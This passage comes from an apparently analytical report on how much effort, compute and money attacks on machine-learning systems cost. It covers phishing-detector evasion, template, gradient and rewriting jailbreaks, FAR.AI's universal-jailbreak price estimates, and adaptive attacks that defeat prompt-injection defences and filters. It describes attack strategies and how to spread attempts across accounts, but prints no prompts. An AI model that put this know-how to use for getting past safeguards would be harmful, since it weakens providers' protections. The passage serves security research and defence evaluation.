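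In July 2022 this detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of the pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites, and it passed these to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The rest of the pages they reviewed had produced uncertain results for other reasons, such as a logo missing from the detector's training data.

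The tricks on the 100 pages took little effort. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found no page that appeared to have been made using gradients, though they concede that they could not prove how a page was made without asking the attacker.

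The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "safe" verdict and never reached the analysts, and a good gradient-based attack is designed to produce that verdict. The study is therefore better evidence that low-effort attacks are common than that high-effort attacks are absent.

### A contest that counted queries

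Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained the records of a 2021 contest run by security practitioners. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter each page's code to get past seven detectors without changing how the page looked to a visitor. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as a success, so a perfect score was 70. Throughout the 42-day contest, a public leaderboard ranked contestants by successes and by how few queries they had used.

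Four teams scored 70:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Measured in queries, the winners' attack took the least effort, with about half as many as the third-placed team and 3% as many as the fourth. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, so they spent up to 84 person-days. The third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12, so it spent at most 12. At those maximums, the winners spent 72 extra person-days to save 288 queries, or a quarter of a day per query. Few attackers outside a contest would spend that much time to save queries. The fourth team probably automated its thousands of queries and may have done little work by hand.

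The winners almost certainly worked less than 84 days, because they were also waiting on their rivals, an approach they described as wait-and-see. They said they had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, until they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt part of this account. The winners had made their first submission ten days before the runner-up finished, and they submitted nine pages that beat every detector only seven hours after the runner-up was done. Everyone had also known since day 12 that the query count to beat was 608. Apruzzese and colleagues think the top two would probably have used more queries without that early result.

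The low counts therefore partly reflect the scoring rule, and a criminal who wanted working phishing pages could have stopped on day 12. The contest shows that a query count can leave out a lot of labour, but the exact amount is unknown because the logs record submissions, not hours.

Expertise mattered in a similar malware contest in 2020. The best detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector using a simple, already well-known repackaging technique.

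### What practitioners' systems allow

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access, and compared the answers with what papers on six kinds of attack assume. The attacks are poisoning, backdoors (which make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger), evasion, model stealing, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and attribute inference (working out general properties of that data).

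Among participants, 32.8% let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but gave no other access, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Black-box evasion was possible against 34.6% of the systems and white-box evasion against only 4.1%.

The assumptions about training data matched practice less well. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could reach their training data directly. An attacker might still alter data at a public source, but 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in a survey that Grosse and colleagues used changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, while 30.3% took none and 20.4% took under 10%.

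Query budgets showed a similar gap. The table compares the number of queries published attacks needed with the number participants' systems allowed. Another 19.1% of participants didn't answer.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Participants' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
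| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Researchers concentrated on the middle of this range, where few systems were. Their attacks still have some use, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever queries are unlimited. Such an attack fits about 24% of the systems (the sum of the bottom three rows), while one that needs only a handful of queries fits up to 44%. Needing fewer queries can therefore nearly double the share of systems an attack fits, which supports Grosse and colleagues' advice to study attacks that need fewer than 100.

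These figures don't apply directly to language models. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many participants ran small models on data with fewer than a thousand features. A company that sells access to a language model wants customers to send many queries, and it probably trained the model largely on text from the public web. Both facts put an attacker in a better position than in this sample.

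### Why documented attacks may still be low risk

A company also has to decide whether a defence is worth its price. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that for most companies a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't reliably fool, isn't. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, and a share p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed. A robust model stops the attacks from having any special effect, but loses z in accuracy on everything. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

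$$z = pA$$

When accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training it can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

The result changes a lot if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. When a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

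$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

If k is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the company could give up almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even, not counting training costs. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. Their advice therefore depends mainly on attacks being rare.

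Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack type and access. They consider every white-box attack impractical, because someone who knows that much about a company's systems usually has an easier way to harm it. For example, a person who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could alter the patient's record instead. With less than white-box access, they call poisoning unrealistic and regard model stealing and the extraction of training data as solvable by other means. They rate only evasion with partial or black-box access as realistic. The ratings are their own judgement, and the version published in 2025 adds that the ratings apply to the average company and not to every target.

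They then examine eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In six, researchers or other outsiders had demonstrated or disclosed a weakness, with no confirmed malicious use. One team copied a translation service for a single pair of languages, but copying the whole service would require repeating the work more than 5,000 times. Another team fooled Proofpoint's spam filter but didn't attack the other parts of the company's detection system.

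The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system. Thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial-recognition check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser. In the remaining case, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, and Microsoft denied it.

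Some of these cases are weaker evidence of low risk than others. The translation example shows that the attack wouldn't be worthwhile. But when researchers report a flaw and the company fixes it, as happened with the antivirus maker Cylance, we know only that no malicious use came to light before the fix. Raff and colleagues agree that Cylance needed a more robust model, since anyone could buy the product and take it apart. The same is true of a language model with downloadable weights.

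They also single out governments, banks and companies that supply models to others as targets that should worry now. They think everyone else should plan for robustness in the long term, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route if companies close all the others.

### Access assumptions for language models

Researchers who attacked image classifiers usually limited how much they changed each pixel, for example to 8/255 of its range, so that the picture still looked the same to a person. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on language models have no comparable limit. Harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so researchers accept almost any text as a valid attack. They also let attackers alter the model through fine-tuning or pruning (removing parts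 of it). That would have been pointless against an image classifier, since an attacker who could retrain it could train it to be wrong.

Rando and colleagues argue that without clear limits on attacks, researchers cannot compare defences or measure progress. They also discuss the opposing view that researchers have finally stopped studying toy problems, since real attackers never obeyed limits on pixel changes. They want each paper to state whether it demonstrates a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for papers that aim to advance understanding.

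The pixel limit did not restrict an attacker's effort, since finding a tiny change to an image can take thousands of queries. For papers about real security problems, a limit on queries, money and working hours might be a more useful replacement than a limit on the text.

Xu and colleagues' table of 34 jailbreaks gives a rough, recent count of what researchers assume. Only six need the model's weights, so the complaint about unrealistic access applies less to jailbreaks than it did to older attacks. However, 24 need repeated feedback from the target, including 18 of the 28 that work through queries. A provider that notices long runs of refused requests from one account could make most of these attacks harder to carry out.

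Xu and colleagues chose representative methods, not every published one, and a different selection gives a different impression. *One Leak Away* (2025) compares another set of jailbreaks, at least seven of which are white-box. It also puts attackers who can't query the target, but have the public model its developer built it from, in a separate category.

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (2025) objects, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, that white-box methods need access that commercial systems don't give attackers. A second objection, similar to Raff and colleagues' point about medical scans, is that somebody who can train away a model's refusals has little need to search for a jailbreak. White-box jailbreaks seem to matter mostly when a prompt found on an open model also works on a closed one, or when developers use them to test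 their own defences.

The terms for attacker access are still as inconsistent as they were in 2022. *TASO* (2025) counts an attacker who can see token probabilities as black-box, Nasr and colleagues call the same access black-box "with logits", and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it grey-box. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses only white-box and black-box. Xu and colleagues list the LLM-Adaptive attack as black-box with a stand-in model, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* lists it as grey-box. Counting papers by these labels would therefore give a different total for each source.

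Some recent threat models make the attacker too weak. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes a "realistic" attacker who sends each request to the target once, with no follow-up, but may use other models to prepare it, with no stated limit on that preparation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also assumes a single prompt and excludes attacks that adapt over a conversation. This restriction makes results easier to compare across systems. But any chat user can rephrase a request after a refusal, so a developer can't infer from a good score that the system would withstand an amateur who keeps trying.

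### Missing attacks or missing reports

A search of a public database finds an attack only if someone noticed it, reported it and described it using the search term. If there were 1,000 attacks, victims noticed one in ten, they reported one in 20 of those, and half the reports used the search term, a search would find two or three. These rates are invented, but they show that the two results Apruzzese and colleagues found for "evasion" are compatible with very different numbers of attacks.

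Some attacks are also easier to notice than others, so any ranking by recorded incidents will favour them. A phishing page has to be public to work, and a provider can find a jailbreak in its own logs. But poisoned data can affect a model for months before anyone uses the trigger, and a rival who copies a model through ordinary queries leaves it working normally.

The way researchers select cases can also hide attacks. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks carried out entirely by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist posts. The exclusion made sense for a study of attacks that use machine learning, but typing prompts by hand is an ordinary way to attack a language model.

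Practitioners may underrate attacks they have never seen, and they may have no way to detect them. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and were so uninformative that the researchers didn't use them. Their questions about access are more reliable, because a manager who has never detected an attack can still know whether outsiders may query a model. But even these answers can miss indirect access through public data. Among participants who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources.

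Providers can see more than either group because they have the prompts and account records, and their threat-intelligence reports are a better place to look for jailbreaks than an incident database. But providers can't see what people do with models downloaded to their own machines.

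## Experiments that measure the cost of a jailbreak

Researchers can also measure the cost of a jailbreak by attacking a model themselves and recording the resources they use. Most record only the attack success rate (ASR) within a fixed number of queries, which is a poor measure of effort. Suppose two models each receive up to ten attempts at the same harmful request, and one complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Both score 100%, as *Risk Under Pressure* points out, though the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

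Counting attempts is only a partial remedy because the work in each attempt differs so much between attacks. An attempt can mean picking a ready-made template and sending it, or calculating gradients and comparing 128 candidate prompts before choosing one.

### Compute needed to break half the requests

*Risk Under Pressure* plots success against compute instead. For a limit of λ attempts, let R(λ) be the share of requests that the attack breaks, and C(λ) the average FLOP it spends per request, given that it stops at the first success. Plotting R against C as λ rises gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary of the curve is the compute at which risk first reaches 50%:

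$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

The experiment covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and allowed at most ten attempts per request. It compared a gradient attack (GCG), an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, and an attack that picks at random from eight known templates. The main set of requests was 200 from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

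Four of the models are successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3. The table shows the compute, in trillions of FLOP, needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Training stage | Gradient attack | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After training on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
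| After training on preferred answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After training on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

At the third stage, the gradient attack needed about 13 times as much compute as the templates. Templates reached 50% success with half the compute of rewriting, although rewriting would rank as the biggest threat to this model by success rate alone. The table also shows that later training undid some of the protection. Templates worked on 50% of requests after the second stage and 90% after the last stage, which produces the version a developer would normally release.

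Larger models were harder to break, mainly with the gradient attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the gradient attack's cost 20-fold but the templates' cost only 2.8-fold, and templates still succeeded on 94% of requests. A developer who tested only with the gradient attack would badly overestimate how much size protects a model from templates, which users can type into a chat window.

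Extra safety training had mixed effects too. A version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training took slightly more compute to break with templates (24.5 trillion FLOP, up from 21.2). But the gradient attack, which never reached 50% success on the ordinary version, reached it on the safety-trained version with 189 trillion FLOP. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the training used harmful requests in ordinary language and so didn't prepare the model for the odd strings that gradient attacks produce. The compute needed for a template attack on this model also varied about fivefold between types of harm. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least, which is the opposite of what a defender would want if criminals gain more from help with hacking.

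The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the FLOP totals. The totals are supposed to include an 8-billion-parameter judge model that reads around 2,000 tokens per attempt to decide whether the attack worked. By the 2NL formula, judging one attempt takes about 30 trillion FLOP, yet the reported total for reaching 50% risk on the smallest model with templates is 8.2 trillion. A real attacker could also read the answers instead of using a judge, which saves compute but takes time that the totals don't include.

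### Converting compute into money

The running times can be converted to a price more directly. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours to work through 200 requests on a single L40S, a data-centre GPU, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. The other two attacks took half an hour to an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request.

*Risk Under Pressure* gives no rental price, so this estimate assumes $1 per hour. At that price, the gradient attack costs 1.5 to 5 cents per request, and the others cost half a cent or less. An attack that works about half the time costs about twice as much per success, so even the gradient attack costs at most about ten cents per success.

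Estimating these prices from the FLOP count gives figures that are far too low. Nvidia rates the L40S at roughly 360 trillion operations per second, so 521 trillion operations would take about a second and a half at that speed. The actual runs took at least 30 times as long because a GPU seldom gets near its rated speed on work like this.

All the attackers described earlier, including hobbyists, therefore have enough compute to attack small open models. The restrictive assumption in a gradient attack is access to the weights, and an attacker with that access can instead train the model not to refuse.

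An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can try developing a prompt on an open stand-in model and sending it to the target. *Risk Under Pressure* simulated this by treating Qwen3-8B as a closed target. Success on the target rose quickly to 15% and then levelled off, so more work on the stand-in seemed to add little. At that rate, an attacker who needs an answer to one particular question would usually fail. It is unclear how much compute this approach saves, because the stand-in has 0.5 billion parameters in the paper's results but 8 billion in its methods section.

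The experiment shows that the compute for a jailbreak can cost pennies. But none of the ten models was a frontier model, so the results don't show how much it would cost to break the best-defended systems.

### Why optimisation once came out ahead

*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024), an earlier comparison, ranked the attacks differently. Boreiko and colleagues also limited the attacker's FLOP, but added a rule that prompts had to resemble natural text. They used statistics on short word sequences from a trillion tokens of text to reject prompts that contained very unlikely sequences. After they adapted each attack to this rule, optimisation clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, even though the rule ought to hurt optimisation attacks the most, since these usually produce gibberish.

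The two results are easier to reconcile given how much search each attack was allowed. *Risk Under Pressure* stopped the gradient attack after ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 in total. That is about half a percent of the roughly 256,000 queries in the usual setting that Nasr and colleagues describe. Stopping early hurts template attacks much less because their attempts don't build on earlier ones.

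The studies also ranked attacks differently. *Risk Under Pressure* compared the cost of reaching 50%, while Boreiko and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded within an allowance. An attack can easily lose the first comparison and win the second. *Risk Under Pressure* also accepted any text and didn't adapt the attacks to a defence. Some of its templates encode the request as a string of letters and digits, which a filter for natural text would probably reject.

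Templates are the better choice for someone who wants a quick result from an undefended model. Optimisation makes more sense for the much smaller group of attackers who have access to the weights, time to spare and a filter to get past. The 2024 ranking comes from models that are now old.

### Calls to the target

People who attack closed models can rent more compute, but every attempt has to go through the provider's systems. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that calls to the target model should be counted separately from compute. Harmful requests use up rate limits and can lead to warnings or a suspended account, so two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can carry very different risks of getting caught. Calls are also easier to count, because outsiders don't know how much compute a closed model uses to answer.

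He and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls per request. These are the averages for four of them:

| Attack | Requests broken | Average calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model, inside a fixed scenario | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight fixed templates | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Random variations of the request | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| Tree search by a second model | 70.3% | 40.3 |

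The ranking depends on the call limit, so a researcher could make either attack look better by choosing the limit. On one Llama model with a limit of five calls, the tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random variations on 43.5%. With 100 calls, random variations succeeded on 96% and the tree search on 91.5%.

Suppose a provider suspends an account after ten harmful prompts. An attacker using random variations would then need four or five accounts per request, while one account would be enough for two requests with the rewriting attack. However, the rewriting attack also requires calls to a second model, which may rewrite a prompt several times before the attacker sends it. In a separate test on GPT-5 with a limit of 20 calls, the attack used an average of 26 calls to the second model per request. He and colleagues treat these extra calls as inefficient, but an attacker might accept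 them because the second model was a small open one that anyone can run on their own machine, where no provider monitors its use.

Cheap attacks did much worse on closed models. In the same test, the fixed templates worked on 86% and 76% of requests to two open models from OpenAI, but only 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random variations worked on about a third of requests to the open models and between 2% and 12% to the closed ones. The price of a template attack on an open model is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial service.

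*Fair ASR* leaves out the price of tokens, conversations of several turns, and the work of writing templates.

An attacker also has to know which attack to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ranked 30 published attacks by how often they had worked on 50 earlier requests, then tried them in that order on 100 new ones, with a limit of five tries per request. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack worked 92% of the time, and the average was 1.14 tries. The attacks used about 1,400 tokens per request, which costs about a seventh of a cent at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

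GPT-5.2 was harder to break. The first attack worked on 36% of requests, and at least one of the first five worked on 77%. When a language model chose the order for each request, the rates rose slightly, to 39% and 79%. The old ranking became less reliable when the researchers put extra defences in front of the model, so a provider can make an attacker's records outdated. But against an unchanged model, a newcomer with someone else's attack library and ranking needs very little skill.

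### A price for a universal jailbreak

These studies all measure the cost of getting a single answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The paper comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also uses the tests for a proposed minimum standard for safeguards.

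The team collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had assembled by hand. It targeted the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. The 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

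The price assumes an attacker who takes the combinations in random order. They screen each one on a few requests, drop it if it fails on more than half, and test the survivors on many more. They stop at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\;\times\;\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big]\;\times\;\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\;\times\;D$$

- c̄ is the average price of one attempt, based on the tokens used and what the provider charges.
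- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per candidate. K₁ is the size of the screen (8 requests), K is the size of the full test (103) and s̄ is the share of candidates that pass the screen.
- n/Σw is the number of candidates the attacker expects to go through. There are n candidates in the pool, and w is each one's chance of passing both the screen and the full test.
- D is a correction for redundancy. It is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and rises as they become variations on one idea.

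The full test is so large because reliability is hard to prove. A test needs 103 requests to have an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

Here is an example with invented inputs. An attempt costs $0.05 and one candidate in ten passes the screen, so the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. They expect to go through 50 candidates, and the redundancy correction is 1.5:

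$$\$0.05 \times 17.5 \times 50 \times 1.5 \approx \$66$$

Without the screen, each candidate would need 103 attempts and the cost could reach $386. Screening also lowered the real estimates, cutting the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

The redundancy correction is the least convincing factor. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. That seems true of the model, but if 20 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker drawing at random from this pool will need about 50 draws whether or not the 20 resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different pool, which might not contain the one trick that works.

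### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Universal jailbreaks cost roughly $100 to $600 where the random search found them. The "greater than" signs mark cases where it found none. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their settings, but the dollar amounts changed considerably. Grok's median price, for example, ranged from $122 to $925 depending on the size of the screen.

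FAR.AI's publicity uses lower figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These come from a simpler calculation, which divides the total spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found (63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini). The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, but by the fuller formula cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where testers jailbroke Grok. The post also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts jailbreaks that work in at least one domain and reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

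Expertise mattered much more than any of these settings. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. A similarly experienced attacker would probably need only one or two tries to break Grok, and their main expense would be their own time. But neither the expert nor the random search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

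### What "more than $14,200" means

When a search finds nothing, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the missing number with a statistical limit. If a share p of all possible combinations works, the chance that n random ones all fail is about

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker should then expect to try at least 330 before one works, and the price of those attempts is a lower bound on the expected cost of a jailbreak.

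The bound therefore depends partly on how many combinations the testers tried. If they had tried 2,000 random combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have doubled without any change to the model. It also applies only to random search through this set of techniques. A different method might find a jailbreak at a much lower cost, or no jailbreak might exist.

The $14,200 figure is hard to derive from the formula. It is the same for all four models, though their prices and token use differ, and it barely changes when the attacker screens candidates. Screening should lower it substantially, because when almost every candidate fails, screening cuts the work from 103 attempts per candidate to about eight. If $14,200 is the price of testing every candidate in full, an attacker who screens first could search through the same number of candidates for around $1,100. That would still be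 more than any price in the table for Grok or Gemini, but FAR.AI's "hundredfold" gap between the weakest and strongest models would shrink to roughly tenfold. The evidence that the models differ doesn't depend on this figure, since the same search found dozens of jailbreaks for two models and none for the others.

The biology results for Grok and Gemini need more caution. In a comparison with human reviewers, the team's automatic judges missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would get credit for about 67% of them, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but some jailbreaks may still have worked without being counted.

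### Costs that the dollar figure leaves out

Timm and colleagues say the price applies to an attacker who already has their tools. If an engineer needed one month and $10,000 to build a similar toolkit, the first chemical jailbreak for Grok would cost about $10,100 instead of $102. The next one would be cheap again, and so would the first one for anybody who got a copy of the toolkit.

The formula also has no term for bans. In the example above, the attacker sends 875 requests for help with weapons or hacking before finding what they want, even without the redundancy correction. If the provider suspended accounts after 50 such requests, the attacker would need 18 accounts. On a service with identity checks, those accounts could easily cost more than the $66.

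The team also left out all adaptive attacks, which change their prompts in response to the target, because running them on so many combinations would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. Readers can therefore infer little from the bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about a skilled attacker who concentrates on one of them.

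Some attackers, however, can skip expenses that the formula includes. A person with a single question doesn't need a jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain, or 103 tests to prove that it does, and can stop at the first useful answer. The dollar figures are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what real attackers spend. They are most useful for comparing models under the same test.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, covers some of them, but it reports the chance that one attempt breaks the model rather than a cost. Its November 2026 reports give 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 tries for the first model and 18 for the second. Attempts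 probably aren't independent, since a model that has refused one version of a request is likely to refuse similar ones. These rates also can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because a single break gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does.

### What the attacker gets for the money

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks the way security teams rate software flaws, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The ratings would cover how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. The cost experiments measure ease of use, and FAR.AI's also measures breadth, but none establishes how much capability the attacker gains.

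These experiments count an attack as successful when a judge model decides that the answer was harmful and responsive, but such an answer can still be wrong. *Fair ASR* adds a quality score, but the score rewards answers for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Timm and colleagues required answers to be detailed enough for an expert to check, but didn't have experts check their accuracy.

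Accuracy is hard to test directly, since nobody wants to try out the instructions for a weapon. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

$$t = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

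Every jailbreak tested on the maths questions got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An attack with a high success rate could therefore be nearly useless to the attacker.

A tax lowers the maximum a rational attacker will pay for a jailbreak. The criminal in the earlier example, who could get $5,000 of use from a protected model or a net $4,100 from a free one, would pay at most $900 for a jailbreak with no tax. If the jailbreak makes the protected model 10% less useful, they get $4,500 from it and will pay at most $400. Once the loss passes 18%, they are better off with the free model even if the jailbreak costs nothing. An open model whose refusals have been trained away works without a convoluted prompt, so it may not have the same loss.

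Timm and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on the tax for safety. They cite a newer paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which indicates that the tax disappears as models become more capable. Without it, the criminal's limit in the example would go back up to $900, which is more than FAR.AI's price for any of the universal jailbreaks it found. The small open models that cost pennies to break are less useful to an attacker. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them, so a jailbreak that cost a few hundred dollars may have given access to nearly everything they could do.

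## Adaptive attacks, expert red teams and bounties

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its price estimates, although a skilled person would probably use one against a well-defended model. Nasr and colleagues show how much this omission can matter. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

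### Breaking twelve defences

Some of the 12 defences add reminders to the model's instructions and others train the model on examples of attacks. The rest put a separate filter around the model or depend on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, followed them in 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but in 96% of the adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed against every adaptive attack. The filter PIGuard did better than most, but 71% of attacks got past it.

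Results for MELON, one of the defences with a secret, give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON's design and 76% of the time with none, so hiding the design would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that otherwise worked.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, which needed very different resources:

| Attack | Access | Effort | Success |
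|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Model weights | About 256,000 queries in the usual setting | 96% on the one defence they tried it on |
| A second model that learns from its score | Mostly token probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per request | 98% and 100% on two jailbreak defences |
| A second model that rewrites earlier attempts | Replies, and the filter's score if there is a filter | At most 800 queries per scenario | 47% to 100% on defended models |
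| Human contest | Replies and the assistant's actions | More than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes | At least one person beat every scenario |

The rewriting attack is the easiest of the three automated attacks for an outsider to copy, because its second model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use. These are some of the attack's results against AI assistants that read outside content. The medians include only the scenarios where the attack worked.

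| Defence | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Success on GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The benchmark's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score against that attack on that model.

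The table also roughly shows how much each defence raises the work factor. PIGuard made a successful attack on Gemini take about three and a half times as many queries. That might discourage a criminal with thin margins, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, so few companies would want it. PromptGuard reduced usefulness by only two points and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 21. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters like these can still block unsophisticated attackers.

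Their attackers could see the assistant's responses and the filter's confidence scores, which someone who hides instructions in a real email normally can't. But an attacker can often buy the same assistant and practise on it, so this advantage matters less for a mass-market product than for a company's private system.

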